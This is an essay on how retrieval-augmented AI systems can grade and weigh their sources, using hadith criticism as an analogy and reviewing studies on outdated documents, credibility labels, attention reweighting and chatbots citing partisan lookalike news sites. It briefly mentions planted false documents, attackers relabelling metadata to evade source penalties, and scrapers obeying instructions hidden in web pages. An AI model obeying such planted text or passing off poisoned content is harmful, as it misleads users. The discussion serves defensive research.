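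A model can answer the older questions well from memory, because the facts had not changed since training. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, used 225 facts that had changed. When they asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it searched once, opened no page and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. It cited an old article on PayPal's site, so the mistake may have come from the search results as much as from memory.

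Reading the current page usually helped. The open model Gemma 4 endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt. When it failed, the model rated the player's new club above the old one partway through its calculation, but reversed the order in its final layers.

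These experiments probably make retrieval look more dangerous than it usually is, because the researchers selected or planted the conflicts. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on current Australian clinical policy. Live web search improved all of them, to between 84% and 95% accuracy, even on questions where the easiest answer to find was outdated or foreign. The benchmark's developers had expected search to lower accuracy on those questions.

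A larger disagreement between a document and the model's memory doesn't show which one is wrong. The AdaCAD method gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested it on 267 questions that a small Llama model could answer from memory, each paired with a wrong document. The model answered 69.7% of them incorrectly with AdaCAD and 19.9% without it.

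### Errors and conditional truths

Sometimes both sides of a contradiction are right. Raja had a prototype system read undergraduate physics textbooks, and it flagged two formulas for momentum:

p = mv  and  p = h/λ

The first formula multiplies an object's mass by its velocity, and works for a car or anything else that moves much more slowly than light. The second divides Planck's constant *h* by a wavelength λ, and gives the momentum of a photon, a particle of light. A photon of green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometers has a momentum of about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁷ kg·m/s, but the first formula would give it none because a photon has no mass.

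If the system had relied only on the better textbook, it would have discarded a correct formula. Raja therefore separates errors, which need correcting, from claims that hold under different conditions, which need those conditions added. All 19 contradictions the prototype found were of the second kind. This shows that software can detect conflicts in real textbooks, but not that it can identify which claim is wrong in a factual dispute. Nobody measured how many contradictions the prototype missed.

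A system could store each claim with the conditions under which it holds, and treat two claims as contradictory only if some case meets both sets of conditions. "Ibuprofen is safe for short-term use" may be true of healthy adults, while "ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding" is true of people on warfarin and is the claim they need.

Hadith critics could miss a condition too. Ibn Hibban declared a report forged because in it the Prophet tells a man to replace a damaged tooth with a gold one, although the Prophet had forbidden gold to men. Al-Dhahabi and Ibn Hajar later objected that men may use gold for prosthetics.

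The condition is often a date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed. A single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. In 50 cases, the researchers kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering. Dates alone made little difference, but when the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A system should therefore record a rule's expiry date as well as its publication date.

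### When the answer is "cannot tell"

A content check needs a third verdict besides "consistent" and "contradictory" for claims it can't evaluate. Labeling those claims consistent makes them look as though they have passed the check, and labeling them contradictory makes the system reject true news that only one reporter has found. Raja calls the third verdict "unverifiable" and compares it to *tawaqquf*, the scholars' term for suspending judgment. In the ISNAD test, most ordinary prose received this verdict, which severely limited what the system could answer.

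Pham Van and Tran show when a system should decline to answer. Give it 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, giving it earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, so the system should answer only if *q* is above 1/2. If a wrong answer costs *L* points instead of one, the condition becomes

q > L / (1 + L)

For a question about a dangerous drug combination, *L* might be 9, and the system should then be at least 90% sure.

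A source's track record helps estimate *q*. Suppose the model's memory is right 60% of the time on some subject, its errors are independent of the source's, and two wrong answers never match. If the memory and the document disagree, the probability that each is right depends heavily on how reliable the source is.

| Source's usual accuracy | Document is right | Memory is right | Neither is right |
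|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| 40% | 21% | 47% | 32% |

With the good source, the system should follow the document on the everyday question and decline to answer the dangerous one. With the poor source, it should decline both, since even the better answer is more likely wrong than right. A fixed rule such as "trust the document" or "trust memory" can't produce these decisions. In Pham Van and Tran's tests, a system given the true share of correct documents beat the best alternative by up to 26 points on a scale of correct minus wrong answers per hundred. A real system would have to estimate that share.

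Giving a model the option to answer "cannot verify" may reduce false answers. Walters and colleagues found that requiring a final answer line, which in most prompts allowed that option, lowered Luna's rate of endorsing false claims by 17.5 percentage points. The fixed format may have caused some of the drop.

But models can also decline when the passage is true. In Lai and Huang's experiment, GPT-5.1 answered 958 questions correctly under the first prompt, both when given the true passage and when given the false one. On 186 of them, the checking prompt made it accept the false passage and decline to answer from the true one. A developer who counts only how often a model declines would miss this, so the test has to include true passages as well as false ones.

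## Turning grades into weights, rankings and refusals

A source's grade affects an answer only if the system acts on it. For each level of his scale, Ibn Abi Hatim stated what scholars could do with a transmitter's reports, from using them as proof to ignoring them. A retrieval system can act on a grade at several points between the search and the answer.

| Method | What happens to a page with a low grade | Main drawback |
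|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The system removes it before the model reads anything | Anything the page had right is lost |
| Reranking | It moves down the list, perhaps out of the pages the model reads | An irrelevant page may take its place |
| Weighted voting | Its answer gets a smaller vote, as in RA-RAG | The model has to answer once per source |
| Marking | The model reads it with the grade attached | The model may ignore the grade |
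| Reducing attention | It has less influence on the model's calculations | The developer needs access to the model's internals |

### Marking, filtering and attention

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, placed a label of high, medium or low credibility before each document. Most models of the time used the labels poorly. On a news quiz in which three of every four articles were fake, the labels raised ChatGPT's score from 23.1% to 40.8% but lowered the largest Llama 2 model's from 43.0% to 27.9%.

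Pan and colleagues then trained models on about 15,000 examples that included explanations of how the labels bore on the right answer. A small Mistral model scored 61.3% on the quiz after this training, while a version without it scored 31.5% when given the same labels. The labels in the training data reflected only relevance, but the models also learned to use labels based on a document's age or source.

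They combined these factors by taking the lowest:

label = min(relevance after a deduction for age, reliability of the source)

An excellent guideline about the wrong drug therefore gets the same "low" label as a lie about the right one. The model can safely ignore both, but showing the label to readers would wrongly suggest that the guideline is unreliable.

Pan and colleagues argue against filtering out low-grade documents because grades are imprecise and a discarded document may contain something useful. Their evidence is weak because they compared their trained model with untrained models that had discarded them, so the training alone could explain the difference.

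*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the grades inside the model. A language model processes text in small units called tokens. For each token, it calculates how much attention to give to the others, as weights that add up to 1. Many components called attention heads do this in parallel. CrAM works in four steps.

1. Find the heads that matter. On about 100 practice questions with a known false document, reduce one head's attention to that document and measure how far the probability of the wrong answer falls. Keep the heads with the largest effect.
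2. Rescale the documents' grades so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: s′ = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
3. In the chosen heads, multiply the attention to each document by s′.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the shop's post about ibuprofen and warfarin, 0.3 to the guideline and 0.2 to the question. If the post has the lower grade, its share becomes 0, the guideline's rises to 0.6 and the question's rises to 0.4.

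If three good pages have grades of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the rescaling in step 2 turns these into 1, 0.5 and 0. The chosen heads then give the third page no weight, just as they would a forgery. A developer could avoid this by using the original grades.

Deng and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B four Wikipedia passages and one false document for each trivia question. The model answered 36.8% of questions correctly without protection, and 64.3% when the false document was absent. With perfect grades, marking scored 53.5% and CrAM 64.4%. When GPT-3.5 assigned the grades, marking scored 49.5%, filtering 57.7% and CrAM 62.2%.

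### The methods compared in 2026

A later comparison was less favorable to CrAM. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used questions that require facts from several documents and added one false document to each set of documents. They ran every method with perfect grades and again with grades estimated by a language model. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B on one of three sets of questions.

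| Method | Perfect grades | Estimated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| Filtering | 49.9 | 38.6 |
| CrAM | 50.8 | 33.4 |
| ReliableRAG, version TBS | 53.4 | 40.3 |
| ReliableRAG, version SBS | 55.1 | 32.3 |

The model scored 19.3% without grades. The figure for filtering with perfect grades is the model's score without the false document, since perfect filtering would remove only that document.

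Marking, filtering and CrAM scored within 2.4 points of one another when the grades were perfect. When the grades were estimated instead, marking dropped 9.9 points, filtering 11.3 and CrAM 17.4. A developer with limited time should therefore probably improve the grades before trying cleverer ways to use them.

With estimated grades, CrAM did worse than filtering in seven of nine comparisons across three models, and better in only one. This may be because, when a question needs two documents and one wrongly gets the lowest grade, CrAM suppresses half the evidence. Pan and colleagues' trained model scored only 5.8% with perfect grades, mainly because it wrote long explanations instead of short answers, so the test doesn't show how well it used the grades.

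ReliableRAG splits documents into short statements and grades each one separately, so a false statement can be removed without discarding the rest of the document. A language model grades each statement using its own judgment, so the method checks content rather than the source's reliability, and it will be least useful for facts the model doesn't know.

The attention method in *CrEst* (2025) needs no separate grader because it estimates credibility from agreement among the retrieved documents. This can fail when most of them are unreliable. Like CrAM, the method also requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a closed model over the internet can't use either, but can still filter, rerank and mark documents. With marking, the model still decides how much weight to give each document. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could override a model's preference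 for better sources, so the system should remove duplicates first.

### Multiplying similarity by a source prior

A source prior is a grade that a designer assigns before looking at any evidence about the particular page, usually according to the type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply it by the similarity score:

score = similarity × prior

| Prior | Where the document comes from |
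|---|---|
| 0.30 | Text written by AI |
| 0.35 | Origin not known |
| 0.40 | Posts by ordinary users |
| 0.50 | Blogs |
| 0.70 | Reports by organizations |
| 0.75 | Established news outlets |
| 0.90 | Government bodies |
| 0.95 | Peer-reviewed work |

They chose these figures by judgment. They tested the system on 120 health documents and ten queries. For each query, it fetched the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. The average number of relevant documents among those five rose from 2.4 to 3.6 (a Precision@5 of 0.48 to 0.72).

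The effect on false documents was much smaller. Ten of the 120 documents contained misleading or false medical claims, and their share of the top five fell from 0.32 to 0.28, though it rose for two of the ten queries. Removing false documents therefore can't account for most of the gain in precision. The researchers defined relevance by topic, not source, so the relevant documents in this small collection probably happened to come from source types with high priors.

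Even the small reduction depended on accurate metadata, because every false document carried a label identifying it as AI-generated or user-generated. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that an attacker could avoid the penalty by choosing a better label, as hadith forgers did when they attached a respectable isnad to a forged report.

### When the prior buries the right page

In the warfarin example, the guideline had a similarity of 0.82 and the shop's AI-written post 0.84. If the guideline counts as peer-reviewed, its score becomes 0.82 × 0.95 = 0.78 and the post's becomes 0.84 × 0.30 = 0.25, so the guideline now ranks first.

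Suppose a patient on warfarin asks whether an herbal pill contains ibuprofen. A pharmacist had the pill tested, found ibuprofen, and wrote about the result on a blog. No other page answers the question. The system passes three pages to the model.

Besides multiplication, the table shows a weighted average, which other systems use:

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × grade

Here α is the share of the score that comes from the grade. The similarities are invented.

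| Page | Similarity | Prior | Similarity × prior | Average, α = 0.2 | Average, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's blog post | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| News story about herbal pills | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Government advice on herbal products | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Journal article on warfarin | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The blog post ranks first by similarity alone but last after multiplication, so the model never receives it. The model instead receives three respectable pages, none of which mentions this pill, and may tell the patient that there is no evidence that the pill contains ibuprofen.

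The average with α = 0.2 keeps the blog post in first place and ranks the guideline above the shop's post, by 0.85 to 0.73. A small α thus favors the better source when pages are almost equally relevant, but still lets a clearly more relevant page rank first. It protects less against attackers than multiplication does, because people who plant false pages can write them to match a question closely. With α = 0.2, the shop's post would overtake the guideline if its similarity were more than 0.16 above the guideline's. With multiplication, its similarity would have to be more than three times the guideline's.

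No value of α is right for both problems. It is better to check first whether each page answers the question, then compare grades only among the pages that do. RA-RAG similarly skips sources that have nothing relevant. The system would then find that only the pharmacist's post answers the question, and would either answer with a warning or decline, depending on the minimum grade its designer has set for a lone source.

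### Learning grades from feedback

Instead of fixing the priors in advance, a system can adjust them as users report whether its answers were right. In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, each source *i* starts with a reliability score Rᵢ of 10. If an answer made use of the retrieved documents, the system updates the score of each source that supplied one:

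Rᵢ ← Rᵢ + f(d) if the answer was correct

Rᵢ ← Rᵢ − f(d) if the answer was wrong

Here f(d) estimates how much document *d* contributed to the answer. One method leaves out different sentences and measures how much the answer changes. Another uses the known right answer and a trained evaluator. The system then rescales the reliability scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them with the usual reranking score, as in the formula with α above.

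The researchers made six sources from Wikipedia pages and damaged between 0% and 100% of the material in each. In one setup, every source covered all the questions, and random words replaced parts of the right answers. In the other, each source held only about a third of the documents, some of them damaged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after 500 questions of practice. A slash separates the results for the two ways of calculating f(d).

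| Model and coverage | Damaged sources, no grades | Damaged sources, learned grades | Undamaged sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, full coverage | 30.6 | 42.7 / 49.9 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3B, partial coverage | 28.7 | 30.6 / 29.9 | 44.2 |
| Llama 8B, full coverage | 37.4 | 46.6 / 43.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama 8B, partial coverage | 34.4 | 37.4 / 37.2 | 49.0 |

When every source covered everything, learned grades recovered at least half of the lost accuracy. One score was higher than with undamaged sources, so something besides the grades must have differed between the systems. When coverage was partial, the grades added only one to three points. As in the pharmacist's problem, the most reliable source often lacked the page that answered the question, and its high score lifted its irrelevant pages above the right one. The researchers had already lowered α from 0.5 to 0.2 for this test to limit this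 effect.

Partial coverage is normal on the web, so the second test is more realistic. Feedback from real users would also be less accurate than the known answers used here. The blockchain, a shared public record that no single party can quietly alter, shows who changed a score and when, but not whether a user was correct to call an answer wrong.

The update rule also adds up credit without dividing by the number of uses. Suppose f(d) is always 1. A source that has contributed to 500 answers, 60% of them correct, gains 300 − 200 = 100 points. A source that has contributed to 50 answers, all correct, gains 50 and ranks below the first. The hadith critics avoided this problem by asking what share of a man's reports other students confirmed.

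Feedback will never cover more than a small part of a large collection. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, spread it from the pages that have it to related pages. A program first marks which pairs of pages support or contradict each other, and which share a source. The system then looks for trust scores τ between 0 and 1 that make the total of these penalties as small as possible:

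- (τᵢ − τⱼ)² for each pair that agrees or shares a source, so that their scores stay close;
- (τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² for each pair that contradicts, so that one score is high when the other is low;
- (τᵢ − yᵢ)² for each page with feedback, where yᵢ is near 1 if users found it reliable and near 0 if they did not.

The system weights the penalties for pairs by the program's confidence in the relation.

Two contradictory pages can both be wrong, but the second penalty is as large for two scores of 0 as for two scores of 1. If users have marked one page as false, and the system's only information about another page is that it contradicts the first, minimizing the total penalty gives the second page a score near 1, whereas a hadith critic would not have vouched for a narrator just because he contradicted a known liar.

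Li and Chen tested the effect of marking and reranking separately, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and feedback on 30% of the documents.

| Use of the trust scores | Correct answers | True documents among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 54% |
| Marking | 35% | 54% |
| Reranking | 41% | 87% |
| Both | 46% | 88% |

Reranking helped more than marking because it replaced most of the false documents, while marking left them in the model's input. The two together worked best. The conditions were favorable, however, because the feedback came from the researchers' knowledge of which documents were false, and the sources they invented for this set of questions were either entirely truthful or entirely false. In a related test, removing the links between documents from the same source lowered the score from 49% to 44%. The method still helped when 40% of the feedback was wrong.

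### Combining the grades in a chain

So far, each page has had one grade. When several programs pass a claim along, the system has to combine their grades. Suppose a scraper (a program that copies text from pages) passes on 95% of claims accurately, a summarizing program 90%, and the model that writes the answer 80%. The weakest-link rule takes the lowest figure, 0.8. Multiplication gives

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.684

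If the programs' errors are independent and no later program repairs an earlier mistake, multiplication gives the chance that all three passed the claim on accurately.

As a probability, the weakest-link rule is the more optimistic of the two, although it sounds stricter. The programs damage 5%, 10% and 20% of claims. If they never damage the same claim, 35% end up damaged and 65% get through. If the worst program mishandles every claim that the other two mishandle, only 20% end up damaged and 80% get through, so 0.8 is the best case. Real programs probably fall between 0.684, which assumes independent errors, and 0.8, because a badly printed formula is likely to cause trouble for all of them.

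The weakest-link rule also ignores the length of the chain. A chain of ten programs, each 95% accurate, scores 0.95 under this rule but 0.60 if the accuracies are multiplied. Raja notes a related problem in the ISNAD framework, which uses the weakest-link rule. If a claim passes through the same careless program twice, its grade doesn't change, although two passes are worse than one. The software records the repetition but does not yet penalize it.

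The rule is easier to defend when grades are words. "Reliable" and "weak" can't be multiplied, but one can still say that a chain with a weak transmitter is no better than weak. The rule doesn't determine how much worse the chain might be.

Using words also avoids false precision when nobody has measured the error rates properly. A program that got 9 out of 10 audit questions right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even if each of the three figures above were off by at most 0.05, the product could be as low as 0.57 or as high as 0.81, so the last two digits of 0.684 would be meaningless. Raja therefore gives every transmitter an ordered grade first and adds an error rate only if test data support it.

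Verbal grades such as "acceptable" don't quantify risk. A system that must be 90% sure before it calls two drugs safe together needs a probability. Once a program has gone through several hundred relevant audits, a decimal with its margin of error is better than a word.

### How the ISNAD framework decides

Raja designed the ISNAD framework for encyclopedia-like knowledge bases that AI programs compile in advance. Its central registry has a separate entry for each transmitter in each subject. A transmitter can be an original source, a scraper, a particular version of a model, or a person. Each entry gives the transmitter's grade in that subject, which is reliable, acceptable, weak, rejected or not yet graded.

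Grades change in response to tests, audits of published claims, agreement or conflict with other chains, and human reviewers' verdicts. Raja interprets accuracy as a program's error rate and uprightness as its resistance to manipulation. A scraper that obeys instructions hidden in a web page therefore lacks uprightness, even if it copies text accurately. Raja also warns that a company may change a model without changing its name or version number. The new model then inherits a grade it hasn't earned, and only regular retesting protects against this.

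Every claim carries a record of the chain of transmitters it passed through. If a step is missing from the record, the chain can't rate higher than weak. Otherwise the chain generally gets the grade of its weakest transmitter, with an exception for programs that rewrite text.

The exception comes from hadith scholars' distinction between transmitting a report word for word (*riwaya bi-l-lafz*) and transmitting its meaning (*riwaya bi-l-ma'na*). They often held transmission by meaning to a stricter standard because the transmitter had to understand the report as well as remember it. Raja treats extraction, cutting into passages and lossy summarizing as steps that can only lose or damage information, and applies the weakest-link rule to them strictly. A language model that writes new text from its input can also repair damage or introduce errors from its own memory. The model can always lower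 a chain's grade, but it can raise that grade only as far as the model's own, and only if other evidence supports the repair.

Suppose a scraper misreads a dose of 5 mg as 50 mg, and the model that writes the entry changes it back to 5 mg because that is the usual dose. The model may be right, but it would have made the same change if the page had been about an unusual patient who needed 50 mg. Under Raja's rule, the chain keeps the scraper's low grade until an independent chain also gives 5 mg.

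Independent chains can raise a claim's grade, up to a limit, if at least one of them meets a minimum standard. The software counts two chains as independent if they share no transmitter, model family or original source.

The framework then combines the chain's grade with the result of the content check. The four chain grades take their names from the classes of hadith: *sahih* (sound), *hasan* (good), *da'if* (weak) and *mawdu'* (fabricated).

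| Chain | Content consistent | Content contradictory | Content unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: complete, every transmitter reliable | Serve | Send to a human reviewer | Serve with a caveat |
| Good: complete, but a transmitter is ungraded or only acceptable | Serve with a caveat and look for corroboration | Hold for review | Hold for review |
| Weak: a weak transmitter or a missing step | Hold and look for corroboration | Quarantine | Hold for review |
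| Fabricated: a rejected transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter |

"Serve" means the system may use the claim in answers. Raja considers a contradiction in a sound chain the most valuable case to review, since either the world has changed or the knowledge base contains an error. People review contradictions because language models have been unreliable at resolving them.

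A knowledge base can hold a claim for a week while somebody looks at it, but when a chatbot is searching the live web for a waiting user, "hold" would amount to a refusal to answer.

The table also departs from the hadith critics in how it treats ungraded programs. A chain with an ungraded program counts as good, and the system can serve its claims with a caveat. The critics generally treated a report from an unknown transmitter as unreliable or suspended judgment on it. Raja's choice is understandable, because a new system would otherwise have nothing to serve, but it gives a bad program an advantage until someone grades it.

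### The test on 20,000 physics claims

Raja, the sole author, tested the framework on 20,000 claims from undergraduate physics textbooks. Software added artificial faults to some of the claims, such as changed digits, flipped signs or a dropped "not", at a different rate for each of four simulated programs. Two were scrapers, and two compiled the extracted text into the knowledge base. An error therefore meant a damaged copy of a textbook claim, and the test did not examine whether the textbooks were right.

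The framework used 30% of the claims to learn the programs' grades and the other 14,001 to test its decisions. Raja ran this process ten times with five subjects, so each program could receive 50 grades.

| Program | Share of claims it damaged | Grades it received |
|---|---|---|
| Newer scraper | 1% | Reliable, 50 of 50 |
| Better compiling program | 2% | Acceptable, 50 of 50 |
| Worse compiling program | 15% | Rejected, 49 of 50; weak, 1 of 50 |
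| Older scraper | 18% | None |

The framework quarantined all 4,057 claims (29% of the test claims) whose chain included a rejected transmitter. The record for each claim showed which program's grade caused the quarantine. This useful but unsurprising result confirms that the software follows its rule.

Most of the 4,057 claims the rule rejected were probably accurate, since even the worse compiling program left 85% of its claims undamaged. Ibn Mahdi discarded only transmitters who were mostly wrong, so by his standard this program would have stayed in use. Calling its chains "fabricated" blurs the critics' distinction between a careless transmitter and a liar.

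Three of the four programs received grades that matched their fault rates. The worse compiling program is the most convincing success, because Raja had deliberately left it ungraded at the start. The one failure, the older scraper, is more important. It damaged more claims relative to its use than any other program but never received a grade.

Raja's explanation is that the older scraper appeared too rarely in the learning data, particularly since the registry needs separate evidence for every subject. Sparse evidence is a danger for any system with finely divided grades. But the explanation is hard to reconcile with the described set-up. Each claim went to one of the two scrapers at random with equal probability, so the older one should have handled about 3,000 of the 6,000 learning claims. Whatever the cause, a designer should count the evidence behind each grade and treat a busy program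 with no grade as a risk.

In the main comparison, the framework could serve at most 4.8% of claims, even when human reviewers had time to check half of them. The obstacle was the content checker, which mostly compared words and could seldom produce a verdict. The decision table holds an unverifiable claim for review when its chain is merely good.

None of the claims the framework served were damaged, partly because a simulated reviewer who never made mistakes had settled the reviewed cases. The comparison system, which served claims according to a confidence score, had error rates of about 15 to 16% when serving between 20% and 90% of claims. The framework served only 4.8%, and a system that serves so few can easily make fewer errors by leaving out the difficult ones. A fair comparison would need both systems to serve the same share, but the framework could not reach even 20%.

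The comparison system was also a weak baseline. Its confidence scores came from superficial features of the text, such as whether it contained a formula, and the software calculated them before it added the faults, so they could not have helped to find damaged claims. Raja reports both problems and does not claim that the framework beat the comparison system.

A better content checker would let the framework serve more claims, but it could also expose the gap in the decision table. Claims from the ungraded older scraper were in the "good" row, where an "unverifiable" verdict kept the framework from serving them. If a new checker marked one of these claims as consistent when it was subtly damaged, the framework would serve it with only a caveat.

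Raja tested corroboration separately, because the two physics series rarely stated the same fact in matching words. On pairs of sentences from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, a second chain raised the grade of a weak one in all 603 cases. The software also correctly refused to raise the grade in eight checks, such as when both chains used the same family of models. But editors often write Simple English articles by simplifying the ordinary ones, so many of these pairs may be one source in two wordings. A cleaner test used two textbooks by different authors and produced upgrades in all 104 cases, but it didn't include any cases where the software should refuse.

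The rule for lowering grades needs more work. When Raja made it more lenient, the share of claims served rose from 7.1% to 10.0%, but the number of programs with the right grade fell from two out of four to none. More auditing reduced the share of claims served, from 10.0% with 10 or 20 audited claims per grade to 5.9% with 40 or more, because the framework marked down reliable programs as well.

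One likely reason is that the framework lowers a program's grade once the accumulated evidence against it passes a threshold. If the threshold is three errors, a program that is right 98% of the time will typically reach it after 150 audits. A rule based on the share of errors would not lower a program's grade just because it was audited more often.

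## Telling the reader what a source is worth

An AI system may grade its sources well and act on the grades, yet give an answer that looks the same whether it came from a medical guideline or a shop. Hadith compilers wrote for people who might base a legal ruling on a report, and some compilers told readers how far to trust it.

### Verdicts after the report

The major compilers generally gave the full isnad before each report, and al-Tirmidhi also wrote a verdict after the report. He says the hadith about teaching a child good manners is *gharib* (known from a single chain) and that hadith scholars do not consider its transmitter Nasih strong. He also distinguishes this Nasih from a more reliable Nasih from Basra.

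A reader who knew the transmitters could disagree with al-Tirmidhi's grades. He gave the grade "good and sound" to a report from Kathir ibn Abd Allah that allows Muslims to settle disputes by compromise, though al-Shafi'i had called Kathir a pillar of lying. Al-Dhahabi (d. 1348) cited that grade to explain why scholars did not rely on al-Tirmidhi when he called a report sound. Al-Dhahabi could find the mistake because al-Tirmidhi had included Kathir's name.

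Abu Dawud (d. 889) explained in a letter to the people of Mecca that he had pointed out the serious weaknesses in his hadith collection, and that the reports he left without comment were "usable". Later scholars argued about whether he meant usable as proof or only as corroboration. An AI product that puts warnings on some sources creates a similar doubt about the rest, because a reader can't tell whether anyone has checked them.

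### Grades for whole reports

Later scholars sorted reports into four main grades.

| Grade | Conditions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (*sahih*) | Contiguous isnad, upright and accurate transmitters, no hidden defect, no conflict with better reports | Proof in law |
| Good (*hasan*) | The same, but a transmitter's memory is somewhat weaker | Proof in law |
| Weak (*da'if*) | At least one condition fails | For many scholars, encouragement to good deeds |
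| Forged (*mawdu'*) | Somebody falsely attributed it to the Prophet | None, except as a warning |

A single grade covers several checks, so a reader who sees only "weak" doesn't know whether the chain has a gap or a narrator had a bad memory. The grades also changed meaning. Al-Tirmidhi called a report "good" if its chain contained nobody suspected of lying, it did not conflict with better reports, and similar versions came through other chains. By this definition, a forgetful narrator's report could be good if other chains supported it. Scholars have argued for centuries about what he meant when he called a report "good and sound".

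A weak report may still be true. Ibn Hanbal was strict about isnads when a report concerned what was lawful or forbidden, and more lenient when it encouraged good deeds. Ibn Hajar set three conditions for acting on a weak report: the weakness must not be severe, the report must fall under an established principle, and people acting on it must not be convinced that the Prophet said it. The advice about good manners would probably qualify, since following it would do little harm even if the Prophet never gave it.

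The label on a weak report could be subtle. Ibn al-Salah (d. 1245) told writers who quoted a weak report without its isnad to avoid "the Prophet said" and use a phrase such as "it is reported from him". If the report was forged, they had to say so. The modern scholar al-Albani (d. 1999) objected that ordinary readers no longer recognized such phrasing as a sign of weakness, and he wanted writers to call a weak report weak. A chatbot that writes "some sources suggest" relies on a similar hint.

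### What AI products show

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now commonly link to the pages they cite. A link identifies the page but does not indicate its quality. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 24% of Americans who got news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true.

On May 12, 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its reliability ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses". NewsGuard's own browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month after a free trial, adds a score beside each source after the chatbot has chosen it. OpenAI and Google have not adopted the ratings, although the announcement makes it sound as though they have. Only people with the extension see the ratings, and it presumably doesn't work in the chatbots' phone apps.

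NewsGuard gives the example of an answer about Ukrainian border crossings that cites TASS, the Russian state news agency. The extension shows a score of 15 out of 100 for TASS and advises the reader to "proceed with maximum caution". According to its Chrome store listing, each site also gets a written report on its ownership, financing and practices. A subscriber can therefore see a number, a grade and the reasons for them, which is close to what al-Tirmidhi offered.

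NewsGuard also has its own chatbot, which answers only from about 12,000 publishers the company considers reliable. Users can look up the scores of more than 36,000 sources, so they can at least see how NewsGuard rates a site the chatbot excludes.

Einarsson and colleagues argue that public AI services should measure how trustworthy their sources are and publish the results. They found that the Icelandic service never cited the country's most widely used and most trusted news source. Labels on the cited pages would not have shown this, so a public report should also list important sources that a service never uses.

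### Partisan sites that look like local news

In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts tested how seven chatbots answered questions about American elections. Politico published their write-up on September 25 without repeating the test. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local news outlet. Only one of those 81 answers labeled a site it cited as partisan. In 13 answers, one of these lookalike sites was the only source named in the text itself.

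ChatGPT had the highest rate (70.8%) and Grok the lowest (29.2%). The percentages fit 24 answers per chatbot, which would mean 17 of 24 for ChatGPT and 7 of 24 for Grok. That difference is probably real, but the other five chatbots, at 9 to 13 out of 24, are too close to rank.

The analysts used six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning sites in 11.9%, but NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more during the period.

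Two of the publications were *The Alaska Independent*, which belongs to American Independent Media, and *The Alaska Navigator*, which belongs to the Republican-aligned group One Nation. Their ownership was reported by the *Juneau Independent*, a local news outlet unrelated to *The Alaska Independent*. A chatbot that cites either of the two publications names it correctly, but the name doesn't show who owns it, which is what the reader most needs to know. Hadith critics recognized a form of tadlis in which a narrator hid that his teacher was a weak narrator by calling him by a name few people knew.

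NewsGuard sells labels that address this problem, so it benefits from finding it. The questions also involved the twelve sites, so the 48.2% rate does not apply to election questions in general. The audit did not measure whether readers believed the answers.

A separate test reported by NPR, which has no ratings to sell, supports the main finding for ChatGPT. Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited websites of unknown origin that posed as local news. Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), puts the number at 19 responses, about half of those tested. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so it was evidently possible to do so.

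One of them, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. NPR could not find out who ran it, so we could hardly expect a chatbot to name the owner, but it could have told the reader that the owner was unknown and that the site covered only one candidate.

### Whether labels change what people read or believe

The best-known experiment on NewsGuard's extension predates chatbots. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (2022), Kevin Aslett and colleagues surveyed 3,337 Americans and encouraged a random subset to install the extension, which put a colored shield next to links in search results and social media feeds. Three weeks later, browsing data from 968 participants showed no detectable average change in how much they read unreliable sites. The labels did not reduce false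 beliefs about Covid-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement either. There was some evidence that the heaviest readers of unreliable sites had moved to better ones.

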